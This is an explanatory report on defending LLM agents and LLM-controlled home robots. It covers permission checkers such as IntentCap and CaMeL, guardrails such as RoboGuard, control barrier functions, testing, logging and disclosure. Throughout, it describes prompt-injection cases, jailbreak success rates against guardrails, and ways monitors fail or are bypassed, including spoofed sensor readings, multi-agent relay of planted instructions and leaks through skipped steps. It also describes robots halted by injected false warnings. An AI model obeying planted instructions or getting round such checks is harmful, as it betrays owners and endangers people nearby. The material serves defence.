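The remedy is to make permission depend on the user, the current task and the provenance of the data behind each request. Ordinary code outside the model has to enforce this, because an attacker who can deceive the model could also talk it out of a rule that exists only in its instructions. When the planner asks to run an operation f with the values v₁ to vₙ, the checking code could apply a rule such as

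allow f(v₁, …, vₙ) only if f ∈ P(u) ∩ N(τ), and src(vᵢ) ⊆ Oᵢ for every i

P(u) is the set of operations that user u may perform, and N(τ) is the set that task τ needs. For each value vᵢ, src(vᵢ) is the set of sources that influenced it, and Oᵢ is the set of sources that may supply it. An operation must be in both P(u) and N(τ), so a task can only narrow the user's permissions.

Suppose the owner tells the robot to lay the table, and the robot finds a note with instructions to email the owner's calendar to a stranger. The planner is fooled and requests permission to send the email. The owner may email their own calendar, so the operation is in P(u). But laying the table only requires reading tonight's calendar entry and moving crockery, so sending email is not in N(τ), and the checking code blocks it. That code never reads the note, so the note's wording doesn't affect the check.

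The decision is harder if the owner says, "Send my calendar to my sister. Her new address is on the note on the fridge." Sending is now part of the task, but a guest may have swapped the note. If the provenance condition allows only the owner's words or contact list to supply a recipient, the code still has to refuse the request or show the owner the address and ask them to confirm it.

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents a checker of this kind called IntentCap. It distinguishes four sources: the user's request, workflow instructions, tool descriptions, and tool outputs. Each source may fill only certain fields. In the paper's example, a user wants an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open one issue in a named software repository. Text from the PDFs may go into the body of the issue but may never supply the repository's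 name. A language model proposes a single-use permission to open the issue, and conventional code checks that the repository's name matches words in the user's request. This check also catches the agent's own mistakes, such as reading a table heading as the repository's name.

IntentCap accepted no unsafe action among 3,746 security-related events replayed from existing benchmarks. When the researchers merged its four sources into a single trusted one, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied, so its security in this test depended mostly on distinguishing between sources. Replaying recorded events is an easier test than facing a live attacker, and Zheng and colleagues have yet to measure the checker's speed or test it against attackers who target its source labels. Such an attack could succeed if an owner pastes a stranger's email into a request, because the stranger's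 words may then look like the owner's. The prototype doesn't let text of unclear origin fill any field that confers authority.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies the same principle by having a model write its whole plan before it sees any untrusted text. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposed splitting an assistant into a privileged model that can use tools and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

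With the request about the sister's address, CaMeL would work as follows:

1. The privileged model sees the owner's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the note. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: read the note, extract an email address, fetch the calendar, and send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, software that carries out a program step by step, runs it. To extract the address, it gives the note to the quarantined model, which can only return a value in the form of an email address.
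3. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. The address gets the label "note", and anything derived from it inherits that label.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the labels. It might allow the email only if the owner trusts the recipient, and otherwise refuse or ask for approval.

If the note also tells the robot to unlock the door, nothing happens, because the program has no step for unlocking doors. But a false address on the note does get into the program. Willison acknowledges that his original design had no protection against this. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that CaMeL added the labels and policy checks to deal with it.

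The split can also protect privacy. Extracting an address is much easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run in the owner's home. The company that provides the larger model would then see the request but not the note or the calendar.

Planning every action in advance would be harder for a robot than for an email assistant. Sending a calendar requires few decisions along the way, but the steps for tidying a kitchen depend on what the robot finds there. IntentCap is better suited to tasks like tidying because it checks actions one at a time.

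### What the separation costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks involving office work, banking, travel and Slack messages, with attacks hidden in the data that the tools return. CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later tests support this claim for security but not for usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, found that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The competing system completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code for the comparison, which may account for some of the difference.

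Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with its policy checks on and off, so their results show what the checks cost. They compared it with Randori, an agent of their own that also tracks where data came from. Each agent attempted every task three times without an attack:

| System | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
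|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 2 of 432 | 36 of 48 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 0 of 432 | 31 of 48 |

Sixteen tasks is a small sample, but Garby and colleagues also cite another team's test, in which CaMeL completed 7 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. The checks look hard to justify here, since they stopped only a handful of attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. This is partly due to AgentDojo's design. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file that the plan for the user's task would never include, so planning in advance defeats it without any labels. AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed, whereas an attacker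 who knew how CaMeL worked would concentrate on values such as the recipient's address, which only the checks protect.

Planning in advance also makes agents less likely to complete their tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without any policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks shared among several agents. Success rates fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest. The privileged model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers first had to document the format of every tool's output. Stronger models seem to handle this better, but even they cannot complete a task that the policy forbids, such as paying a bill whose account number appears only in an untrusted document.

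### What still gets through

A user sometimes wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Randori lets a plan mark certain data as trusted in advance, and the attacks got through that exception. Without the exception, Randori blocked the attacks but could no longer do the task, and its overall success rate fell. CaMeL's developers consider this kind of attack outside their threat model.

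With its checks off, CaMeL failed when asked to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool named in the file, which let whoever had written the file control the plan.

CaMeL can also leak information when a program skips a step. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the interpreter skips the removal and never labels the mark as secret, even though the mark now reveals something about the balance. A refusal can also reveal a secret, and because CaMeL retries failed programs outside the part that tracks labels, repeated refusals could reveal it bit by bit. These leaks are harder to exploit than an ordinary injection because an outsider would first need a program with the right structure. Randori runs on a language whose designers have proved, with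 software checking the proof, that it prevents leaks through skipped steps.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies two further gaps. CaMeL trusts the user's initial request completely, and an attacker can still manipulate its output. For example, if a note falsely says that dinner is cancelled, the quarantined model may repeat that to the owner. The policy does not block this because no tool call violates it.

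### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each agent uses it. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the data from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator correctly treated the text as untrusted, but included it in its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated everything from the orchestrator as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

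A robot could make the same mistake. If the home robot's planner copies words from a note into an instruction for the VLA, the VLA cannot detect that a guest wrote them.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The orchestrator can tell an agent to "send the provided content to the provided recipient", while the content travels in a labelled container that the receiving agent's privileged model cannot open. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9%, and no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. The difference between 0.2% and zero is about nine successful attacks in 4,745 attempts,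 so the demonstration is better evidence for multi-CaMeL than the averages are.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different limitation of CaMeL, which checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. If a security team's policy requires approval before anyone disconnects an important computer from the network, CaMeL may run a long investigation and detect only at the last step that the plan lacks an approval step. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of every path it could take and checks them all against the policy before the first tool runs. If a path breaks the policy, the privileged model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

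These successors are research systems, and the results come mainly from benchmarks and recorded events. Companies that deploy agents today can use simpler restrictions.

### The Rule of Two, sandboxes, temporary credentials and approval

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asks developers to limit combinations of abilities rather than track individual values. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

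- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes things or communicates with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision. For instance, an email assistant could read a stranger's messages and the owner's inbox but send replies only to trusted recipients or after the owner has checked them. The rule is easy to apply because a developer can see which tools an agent has without predicting what the model will do.

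The home robot breaks the rule whenever it lays the table, because it reads notes and invitations, can see the calendar, and changes the world by moving plates. Removing its email tool would protect the calendar, but the robot would still have all three properties. Removing its access to the calendar instead would satisfy the rule, but a note could still make the robot put the plates on the floor. The rule is therefore much better at preventing data theft than physical damage. Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege, the practice of giving each part only the permissions required for its task.

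A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. It would stop the robot's planner from sending the calendar to an unknown server, but not from emailing it through a mail server that the sandbox allows. Sandboxes can also have unnoticed gaps, like the cache that Cline's issue-sorting and publishing workflows shared. OpenAI warns that the software connecting a model to its tools doesn't provide a sandbox by itself, so a company has to set one up and test it.

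Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. OpenAI recommends giving each task a token tied to the agent and to the person who started the work. The agent's software exchanges this token for a narrower credential, valid briefly for one resource and action, and keeps that credential out of the model's context. Somebody used Cline's stolen publishing key eight days after the flaw became public, by which time a key that lasted an hour would have expired. But expiry doesn't protect against a prompt injection during the task, while the credential is still valid. Operators also have to cancel a hijacked task's credentials as well as stop the task, because neither step accomplishes the other.

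Human approval can catch a request that passes every automatic check, as long as the person reads it. If the home robot asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 5,000 is malicious, the owner would see a malicious one about every 250 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. The CaMeL paper lists this approval fatigue among the system's limitations, and Meta says its own rule can fail, for example through a user "blindly confirming" a warning. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

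Approval therefore works best for rare actions with serious consequences. OpenAI advises that the request show the proposed effect, the data involved and the destination. The owner has a good chance of noticing an attack if the request reads "Send your calendar to an address found on a note in the kitchen?" instead of "Allow email?", which gives almost no information.

### Identities and permissions inside a robot

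A robot needs authentication and authorisation between its own parts and between itself and the cloud. Each robot needs its own secret key, unlike the Unitree robots that shared Bluetooth keys, and the cloud has to accept that key only for that robot. The robot should also check the cloud's identity, or an attacker could pose as the planner.

SROS2, the optional security layer for ROS 2, applies the same idea to the programs on a robot. The developer gives each program, or group of programs, a certificate that proves its identity and a signed file listing the topics it may publish or read. When a program tries to join, the other programs check both before exchanging data with it. On the home robot, the camera program could publish images but not arm movements. A stranger's laptop on the same network couldn't publish either one.

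These protections depend on how well the developer sets them up. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that SROS2's stored keys, configuration and deployment remain open to attack even when its security features are on. An intruder with root access to the robot may be able to copy a program's keys and impersonate that program. Gong and colleagues mention an attack that hides malicious code in a copy of the SROS2 software, so a developer who installs it to secure a robot would compromise the robot instead. Developers have little research to guide them, since only 2 of the 61 defences that Liu and colleagues collected cover middleware and networks.

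Even a perfect SROS2 configuration controls only who may publish on a topic and does not check what they publish. If a note misleads the planner, the planner becomes another confused deputy, this time inside the robot, and sends bad instructions under a valid certificate on a topic it has permission to use.

A narrow skill interface restricts the instructions themselves. Instead of sending the VLA any sentence it likes, the planner has to choose a skill and fill in its parameters from fixed lists or ranges, for example

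place(item, surface, position)

If the manufacturer allows 12 items, three surfaces (table, counter and dishwasher) and five positions on each, the planner can make 180 requests. Engineers could review all of them, but they could never review every possible sentence. The note telling the robot to put the plates on the floor would fail because the floor is not on the list. Permissions for a task can be narrower still, so that a robot laying the table can move only crockery, and only to the table.

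The checking code has to examine the parameters and ignore any explanation that comes with them. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can describe a harmless plan while the coordinates, speed or object in its request have changed. If the VLA needs its instruction as a sentence, fixed software can build one from the approved parameters, so that a stranger's words never reach the VLA.

A narrow interface makes the robot less versatile. It could no longer lay out a picnic on the living-room floor unless the manufacturer had included the floor as a surface. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who accept the same trade-off for software agents by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks.

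The interface also can't guarantee that the arm does what the planner asked. If a printed patch or a backdoor affects the VLA, the arm can swing into somebody even when the request was a permitted one, such as placing a glass on the table. Only a limit on the movement itself would prevent this.

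## What can stop a harmful movement at the last moment?

A printed patch, a note on the fridge, a backdoor and a forged message attack different parts of the home robot, but each can make the arm hit somebody only by producing a command for the motors. A check at that point can block the command whatever caused it, including a mistake by the model, so it doesn't have to detect the patch or the backdoor's trigger. Engineers use the term "runtime monitor" for a separate component that checks or blocks actions while the system is running.

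*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes two safeguards against harmful movements. A shield makes the smallest change to a proposed action that keeps it within limits, for example by slowing a robot arm near a person. Runtime assurance switches to a simpler, verified controller when the robot is at risk of exceeding a limit. If the robot is holding a glass, that controller might lower it to the table and withdraw the arm.

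The monitor has to be independent of the model it checks. Liu and colleagues warn that if a planner and its judge come from the same model family, receive similar instructions or rely on the same corrupted picture of the room, the judge may repeat the planner's mistake.

### Checking the plan against written rules

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present RoboGuard, which checks a language model's plan before the robot carries it out. The designer writes general rules in advance. In their tests, the rules required the robot to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.

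A language model then applies the rules to the robot's surroundings. It receives the rules, a list of the robot's functions and a map of regions and objects, but not the user's request, which might contain a jailbreak. It works through the rules step by step and writes a specification φ⁽ⁱ⁾ for each one in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. The plan has to satisfy them all:

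φ_safe = φ⁽¹⁾ ∧ φ⁽²⁾ ∧ … ∧ φ⁽ⁿ⁾

For example, if the map shows a child at the table, the rule against harming people might become "never take the knife to the table".

In the last step, conventional software translates the plan into the same notation and traces it through a diagram of permitted and forbidden states. If the plan violates the specification, φ_safe, the software replaces it with one that complies. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies φ_safe, but a language model wrote φ_safe and may have left out a danger.

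RoboGuard was tested on seven harmful behaviours from the RoboPAIR study. Each attack was tried 210 times, using ten wordings of each behaviour in three simulated settings. RoboPAIR succeeded in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could read RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it, the success rate was 5.2%. On a real Jackal robot given 35 harmful requests, RoboGuard reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%. The robot still completed all ten safe tasks, though ten is too few to rule out occasional false alarms.

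The remaining failures came from missing or incorrect specifications. In some tests, for instance, the language model had to recognise that a hammer could also be a weapon. When the researchers removed the model's step-by-step reasoning, attacks in one group of tests succeeded 12.8% of the time, up from 4.3%.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* reports much less favourable results. It tested six guardrails against five kinds of jailbreak in a simulated home, using 300 harmful household tasks and 300 safe ones. The table covers four of the guardrails, with GPT-4o as the robot's planner.

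| Guardrail | What it checks | Attacks that caused the intended harm | Checking time per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 47.7% | None |
| AgentSpec | Each action, against fixed rules | 35.6% | Almost none |
| RoboGuard | The plan, against rules adapted to the scene | 23.9% | 7.6 s |
| MADRA | The request, through a debate between language models | 13.4% | 9.7 s |
| RoboSafe | Each action, against rules from a language model | 5.8% | 22.8 s |

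RoboSafe prevented the most harm but wrongly stopped 91% of the safe tasks, so the robot completed only 11.3% of them, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail. AgentSpec wrongly stopped just 3.4% of safe tasks, but about three quarters of the harm still occurred.

RoboGuard did about ten times worse than in its developers' test. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. The developers used a wheeled robot that mostly moved around and inspected things. The household robot had 17 skills and could start fires or poison someone, so the rules had to cover many more hazards.

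The benchmark also reports that RoboGuard never intervened in 82.1% of attacks. Interventions in the other 18% could have reduced the harm by at most 18 percentage points, but the benchmark reports a reduction of 24. The researchers may have counted an attack as undetected when RoboGuard rejected one plan and then accepted another.

SafeGate, a newer plan check, can request more information when a command is ambiguous instead of having to accept or reject it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) compares SafeGate with RoboGuard and other systems on 230 commands.

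Even a perfect safety check would allow some hijacked tasks. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, give the example of a delivery robot that obeys a false sign and takes a package to Room 103 instead of Room 101. The robot hits nobody and breaks no speed limit, so a safety check would not stop it. Their system also compares each action with a task description digitally signed by the operator. Two language models followed an injected change of task in 109 of 240 trials, and the system rejected all 109 unauthorised actions. The researchers call these results preliminary and have not yet tested the system in a full simulator or on a robot.

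### Limits computed from physical state

A plan may include the step "put the glass on the table" without specifying how fast the arm will move or how close it will come to a person. A control barrier function can limit both, even if the command comes from a VLA that produces no written plan. Ames and Xu (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind.

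The designer chooses a function h of the physical state x that is positive when the robot is safely inside its limit and zero at the limit. If the state changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u, where u is the motor command, the command has to satisfy

∇h(x)ᵀ (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The gain α sets how quickly the robot can approach the limit. When h is large, it can fall quickly, but when it reaches zero, it cannot fall further.

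*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual filter built on this condition. From all the commands that satisfy it, the filter picks the one closest to the command u_nom that the main controller proposed:

minimise over u: ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to the condition above

Suppose the home robot's arm must stay at least 0.3 m from people. If d is the distance to the nearest person, then h = d − 0.3. With a person standing still at 0.5 m, h is 0.2 m. At a gain of 2 per second, h may fall no faster than 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m/s, which is therefore the arm's maximum approach speed. The limit drops to 0.2 m/s at 0.4 m from the person and to zero at 0.3 m. At 0.5 m, the filter reduces a VLA command of 1 m/s to 0.4 m/s and passes a command of 0.2 m/s unchanged.

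If the person at 0.5 m walks towards the arm at 0.5 m/s, the distance shrinks too fast even if the arm stays still, so the arm has to retreat at 0.1 m/s or more. A wall behind it or motors that are too weak may prevent this. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that show in advance where a command can satisfy both the safety condition and the motors' limits. The results cover only systems with linear equations of motion, which are simpler than those of a robot arm.

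The guarantee also weakens when something disturbs the movement. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Ames, 2016) shows that the robot then stays within a slightly larger region than the designer specified. For the home robot, this could mean coming closer than 0.3 m, so the manufacturer should add a margin.

### How far the arm travels before it stops

A safety-rated stop is designed and tested to work even when other parts fail. It may be a button that cuts power to the motors, or a separate controller that brakes the arm when a sensor detects someone too close. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, and IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics, predate language-model robots, but a hardware stop does not depend on what kind of program is moving the arm.

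It does have to act quickly. If an arm moves at speed v, the monitor takes time t to react, and the brakes slow the arm at rate b, the arm travels

s = vt + v²/(2b)

A robot arm moving at 1 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 0.1 m to stop. A monitor with a delay of 0.02 s increases that distance to 0.12 m, and one with a delay of 0.5 s increases it to 0.6 m. If a person is standing 0.5 m away when the danger arises, the slower monitor triggers braking just as the arm reaches them at full speed.

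The slower monitor can still work if the arm moves more slowly. To stop within 0.2 m and so keep the 0.3 m distance, the arm could move at up to about 1.3 m/s with the faster monitor but only 0.37 m/s with the slower one.

Language models that take seconds to check a plan can check it before the robot moves, but they are too slow to stop a movement already under way. Liu and colleagues suggest running fast geometric checks on every movement and slower language-model checks less often, with extra ones when something looks unusual.

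Stopping is not always the safest response. A two-legged robot may fall over if its motors lose power, and an arm that freezes while holding a hot pan over someone is still dangerous. FreezeVLA (Wang et al.) warns that a monitor designed to catch dangerous movement may miss an attack that makes the robot do nothing.

### False readings and permitted steps

A monitor that calculates correctly can still allow a harmful movement if its information is false. If an attacker makes a person at 0.5 m appear to be at 1.5 m, h becomes 1.2 m and the home robot's filter allows the arm to approach at 2.4 m/s. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard would also fail if somebody seriously corrupted its map. One successful attack on the camera could mislead both the VLA and the monitor. A distance sensor connected directly to the safety controller would help, because the attacker would have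 to deceive it too.

Even with accurate readings, a monitor enforces only the limits people set for it. The 0.3 m distance keeps the arm away from people but does not stop it from putting bleach in a cup. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that a robot built for many tasks may need a monitor with an equally broad understanding of danger. Such a monitor would be difficult to verify, and much of a simple monitor's value comes from being easy to verify.

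Permitted movements can also add up to harm. A check that allows movements of up to 1 cm would pass every 1 mm error in the SilentDrift attack. The distance limit would still protect a person from this drift, because it depends on the arm's position rather than the size of its last step. But it would not stop the arm from gradually moving a glass off the table. To catch that, the monitor would need a limit on where the glass may go, or a record of how far the arm has strayed from its intended path.

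### Attacks that make the robot stop

An attacker can also exploit a robot's caution. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, added short, ordinary safety warnings to the transcript of what a simulated home robot heard. The robot's language model had no way to tell a real warning from one played through a hidden loudspeaker. The four models tested stopped the robot in 45% to 84% of cases with the five most effective warnings and no instructions to distrust them.

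Giving different warnings worked better than repeating one. With the model InternVL, three different warnings stopped the robot in 79.2% of cases, compared with 29.2% for the same warning given three times. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, which would be sensible if the warnings really came from different sources.

Telling the models to ignore all audio warnings reduced the average rate of stops from 67.6% to 11.7%, but the models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. One model, Qwen, often acknowledged the false warning instead of continuing its task, so the attack still caused delays. However, Qwen often did this without an attack too.

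These tests used single decisions and short conversations with generated pictures, not a moving robot. The researchers concede that someone close enough to place a loudspeaker could often block the robot's path or unplug it instead. The attack would be more serious if someone compromised an online speech-recognition service, because they could then stop many robots at once.

Steinberg and Gal recommend checking the speaker's voice before the words reach the language model, and using hardware or separate software for safety decisions, but they haven't tested these measures. A voice check should not prevent a visitor from stopping the arm in an emergency. The manufacturer could let anyone stop the arm but require the owner's approval to restart it. This protects people better than availability, since an attacker could keep the arm out of use by repeatedly stopping it.

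### Where researchers have concentrated

Most published defences for robots act late in the control loop. Liu and colleagues counted how many of their 58 attack records and 61 defence records cover each attack surface, and a record can cover more than one surface.

| Attack surface | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Action and tool interface | 29 | 46 |
| Perception and sensors | 29 | 20 |
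| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Execution control | 5 | 18 |
| World state | 4 | 8 |
| Middleware, network and external services | 6 | 2 |

Gong and colleagues also found many runtime guardrails but little work on securing middleware. Their review is only partly independent support for this pattern, because Liu and colleagues used it as a major source when collecting papers.

These counts measure attention rather than risk, partly because some attacks are much easier to study than others. Researchers can test an open VLA in a simulator, but flaws like UniPwn are harder to find without a robot to examine. A paper about such flaws would add only one record to the count, however many robots they affect. Many defence papers describe prototypes that no manufacturer uses, so a large number of them doesn't show that an attack surface is well protected.

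The shortage of middleware research also affects the monitors. If a monitor runs as an ordinary program on the robot's main computer, an intruder with root access can switch it off or send the motors commands that bypass it. A separate safety controller with its own sensor and direct control of the motors' power would be much harder to bypass.

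## How are flaws tested, reported and fixed, and what does the law require?

When someone finds a way past a robot's safeguards, the manufacturer has to fix machines that are already in people's homes. The difficulty depends largely on whether the flaw is in ordinary code or in a model's learned behaviour.

DJI's missing ownership check was a flaw in code. A programmer could write the check once, then test it by logging in as one customer and trying to access another customer's vacuum. If the server refuses, the check works on that server, however the request is worded. DJI's first patch missed some servers, but repeating the test on each one would have shown which.

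A note on the fridge that makes the home robot's planner put plates on the floor is a different kind of problem, because no line of code contains the mistake. The manufacturer can collect similar notes, pair each with the correct plan, and train the planner further:

minimise over θ: mean of L on the notes + λ × mean of L on ordinary tasks

Here θ is the planner's weights and L is its error. The second term is meant to preserve normal behaviour, and λ sets how much it counts. Neither term covers anything outside its own examples. A reworded note may still work, and the planner may generalise too far and ignore a label that says "contains nuts". Both problems have appeared in experiments. The runner that Gleave's team retrained lost to a new blocker, and the retrained SmolVLA learned to ignore colour.

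### What can change within hours

Retraining and testing a model takes time, so the first response is usually to change something around it.

| Change | Example in the home robot | What it leaves open or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The planner can no longer send email | A note can still change how the robot lays the table |
| Filters | Software blocks the note's known wording | A reworded note gets through |
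| Exposed tools | The manufacturer withdraws the skill for placing things on the floor | The owner loses that skill too |
| Model version | The previous planner returns | Its old flaws return, and it may share the new one |
| Network access | The robot goes offline | It loses its cloud planner and cannot download a repair |

Removing a permission or a tool is the most dependable of these changes because it works even if nobody recognises the next attack. A filter is quicker to write but easier to get around.

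Somebody also has to check that the change took effect, because a mistake like Cline's, which deleted the wrong key, leaves the attacker with access. The manufacturer can replace the cloud planner for every customer at once, but a robot that has been switched off for a month still has the old VLA when it is turned back on. The manufacturer could stop the cloud from sending it tasks until it has updated, but then the robot would not work right away when its owner turns it on.

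### A test before each release

A security test means little unless it states what the attacker could do. For the note on the fridge, the manufacturer might assume a guest who can leave one card in view, knows how the defences work, and has bought an identical robot and tested 500 cards on it. The guest doesn't have the model's weights or root access. The number of tries needs to be fixed because an attacker with 50,000 would probably find a better card, and two versions of the robot can be compared only if both faced the same effort.

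The testers then run new trials with the best card in rooms they did not use for the search. Reusing the search trials would make the card look better than it is, because some cards score well by luck.

Each trial should record physical outcomes, such as whether a plate reached the floor, whether the arm came within 0.3 m of a person, and whether the robot froze. Many of the trials can be run cheaply in simulation, but some must use a real arm, because in *Phantom Menace* interference that looked almost harmless in simulation disabled a real robot.

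Even a perfect result has limits. If an attack fails in all n independent trials, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 failures in a row, the card could still work about 1% of the time. Showing that it works less than 0.1% of the time would take about 3,000 trials, all of them failures, and that result would apply only to this card.

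The test also has to report how well the robot does its job with no attacker present. Otherwise, a robot that refuses everything would get top marks. Small losses in performance take many trials to detect. Testers need about 430 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in task success from 95% to 90%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. They would probably miss it with the ten or twenty real-arm trials common in research papers.

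All of this has to happen again after every update to the model, its adapters, its standing instructions or its tools. The repeat tests need new cards as well as last year's, because the update may have made the robot immune to the old ones and vulnerable to others, and defences that stop old attacks have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt.

### The log an investigator needs

After an accident, an investigator has to work out what the planner received and what every later part did with it. For the home robot, that means keeping:

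- the request, and the account or voice it came from
- the images, calendar entries and stored notes in the planner's context
- the versions of the planner, the VLA, their adapters and their standing instructions
- the planner's instruction, the VLA's movements and any intervention by the runtime monitor
- the joint readings, which show what the arm actually did

The version numbers matter because the same note may not affect a newer planner. Language models also choose some words at random, so an investigator may have to run the same input many times to reproduce the mistake.

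An intruder with root access can edit an ordinary log. One remedy is to chain the records together. For each record rᵢ, the software computes a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where H is the function that computes the hash. If somebody alters an old record, every later fingerprint changes. The robot must regularly send its latest fingerprint to a separate system, since an intruder could otherwise recompute the whole chain. The chain cannot stop an intruder from writing false records after the break-in, but it protects the ones that came before.

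A complete log is also a detailed record of life in the house. A robot that saves one camera image per second, day and night, keeps about 31.5 million a year. If it overwrites old images and saves only the ten minutes around a collision, an emergency stop or a complaint, five such events a year would leave 3,000. Those images would probably include the note on the fridge, but the log would miss the invitation that planted a false memory six weeks earlier unless the robot had kept the text. A reasonable compromise is to keep text and version numbers longer than images, though text can be just as private.

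During an attack, engineers should copy the log before doing a factory reset, which may erase the evidence along with the malware. They then have to cancel any credentials the attacker could have reached and delete poisoned notes from the planner's memory, which may be in the cloud, where resetting the robot would not erase them.

### Telling the manufacturer first

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the company repairs it, and the two then publish the details at an agreed time. Under its coordinated disclosure policy, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, asks the researcher to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and settles the publication date once there is a fix or "sufficient mitigation".

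The arrangement depends on the company responding, and Cline did not respond when Khan reported its flaw. Many researchers set a deadline for publishing when they first report a flaw, because publishing early gives attackers a head start and staying silent indefinitely leaves customers exposed without their knowledge.

Weaknesses in a model don't fit this process well. The fix may never be complete, and the same attack may work on other companies' models, as the memory attacks on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did, so the researcher may have to warn several companies. The report also needs more detail, because a claim like "this text fooled the robot" is hard to check without the model version, the tools the model had, and how many attempts failed before one succeeded.

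### Why a CVE number suits software better

The standard label for a published flaw is a CVE number, such as EchoLeak's CVE-2025-32711. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* describe the programme as a voluntary international effort to identify and catalogue vulnerabilities. A record is useful mainly because it lists the affected versions, which an administrator can compare with the installed version to see whether to update. For example, an entry reproduced in *Common Weakness Enumeration*, from Luxembourg's computer incident centre CIRCL, covers a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. The flaw affected versions from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, and two later series up to 17.7.4 and 17.8.2.

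A model's tendency to obey notes has no such boundary. The next version may obey them 2% of the time instead of 5%, and nobody could say which version fixed the flaw. NVIDIA argues on similar grounds that CVE numbers should be assigned to flaws in applications and frameworks, not models. It would leave tampered weights and poisoned datasets to supply-chain checks, and it regards memorised data and susceptibility to adversarial examples as statistical properties that the application's designer has to allow for. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it benefits from a rule that keeps them out of the CVE catalogue. But a working group drafting advice on AI flaws reached a similar view, finding that most of them arise in the applications built on models, according to CVE Board minutes.

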